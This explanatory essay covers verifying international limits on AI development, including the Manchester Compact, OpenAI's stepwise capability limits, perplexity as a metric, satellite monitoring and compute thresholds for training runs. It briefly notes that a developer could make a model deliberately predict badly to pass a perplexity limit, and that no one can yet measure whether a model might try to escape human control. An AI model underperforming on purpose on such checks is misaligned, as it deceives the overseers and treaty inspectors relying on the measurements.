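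Pressure from other countries can help a little, because it spares either rival from making the first move. Britain is attempting something like this. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In late November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The announcement doesn't mention inspection of one state by another. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer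 AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They also acknowledge in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

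| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | Would a rival state's inspectors get in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | No numerical limit yet | Independent experts | Not mentioned |
| Altman and Brockman | Capability relative to people, in steps | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10^24 operations | An international technical body | Yes, American and Chinese ones |

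Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

Perplexity is convenient for inspectors because a sealed computer could run the model on an agreed text and release a single number. But a developer under such a limit would want its model to look worse than it was, and could easily make it predict badly. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity also ignores reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable, and limiting it would push laboratories to do more of that kind of training. Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures.

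The requirement to show adequate safeguards would be even harder to inspect, because an inspector can count operations but no one has a settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing verification before the science can support it, because companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

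OpenAI's leaders have supported some form of international inspection since at least 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed, in *Governance of superintelligence*, an authority similar to the IAEA that could inspect advanced AI systems and require audits. They were more doubtful about stopping superintelligence altogether, which they thought "would require something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo builds such tools and would benefit from the support.

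The American government's position has shifted somewhat. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. By October 2026, Anthropic had signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company may work with such auditors but would never accept ones sent by the Chinese government. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, mainly to coordinate rules and spread access to the technology. No agreement obliges either government to admit the other's inspectors, and a government can support limits on AI for years without having to decide whether to admit them.

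### Could an agreement do without inspectors?

The American–Soviet missile limits of the 1970s relied on national technical means, such as satellites, instead of on-site visits, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The Uppsala database contains ten such promises and seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two states. An AI agreement could copy them by forbidding underground data centers and disguised cooling systems. The host would reveal nothing that the other side's satellites couldn't already see, and neither government would have to persuade its legislature to accept foreign inspectors.

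Daley considers large training runs a reasonable target for early monitoring because they need chips, power and coordination, and leave traces before the model is finished. But satellites can't show what a data center is computing, so an agreement that relied on them would have to keep every site too small for a forbidden run. The table shows how large a site must be to complete a run within a year, assuming H100s running at half their peak speed and 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

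| Size of the run | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 63,000 | 76 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 6,300 | 7.6 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 630 | 760 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | 63 | 76 kilowatts |

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find a site with 10,000 chips, but are unsure they would find one with 1,000. Satellites and spies could therefore probably support a limit of 10^27 operations, and perhaps one of 10^26, but not the 10^24 in the draft treaty. In December Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so even a limit of 10^26 would not have restricted most of them.

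A freeze on building large data centers might work better. Outsiders can see construction, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a freeze would probably slow both countries down. It wouldn't stop them, because better algorithms would keep getting more out of existing chips. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer after training, without a new training run to detect. The country with more chips would also want the freeze to start sooner than the other country would.

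National technical means have always included listening to a rival's signals, but a promise not to interfere with such monitoring would be hard to apply to AI. A missile treaty could forbid the Soviets to encrypt some of the data their missiles broadcast during test flights. No company would agree to leave its network open so that a foreign agency could check its training runs, and no government would ask it to. Without inspectors, however, each government would have a stronger reason to break in, and an agency that hacked a laboratory to count the computing operations used in training could also copy the model's weights.
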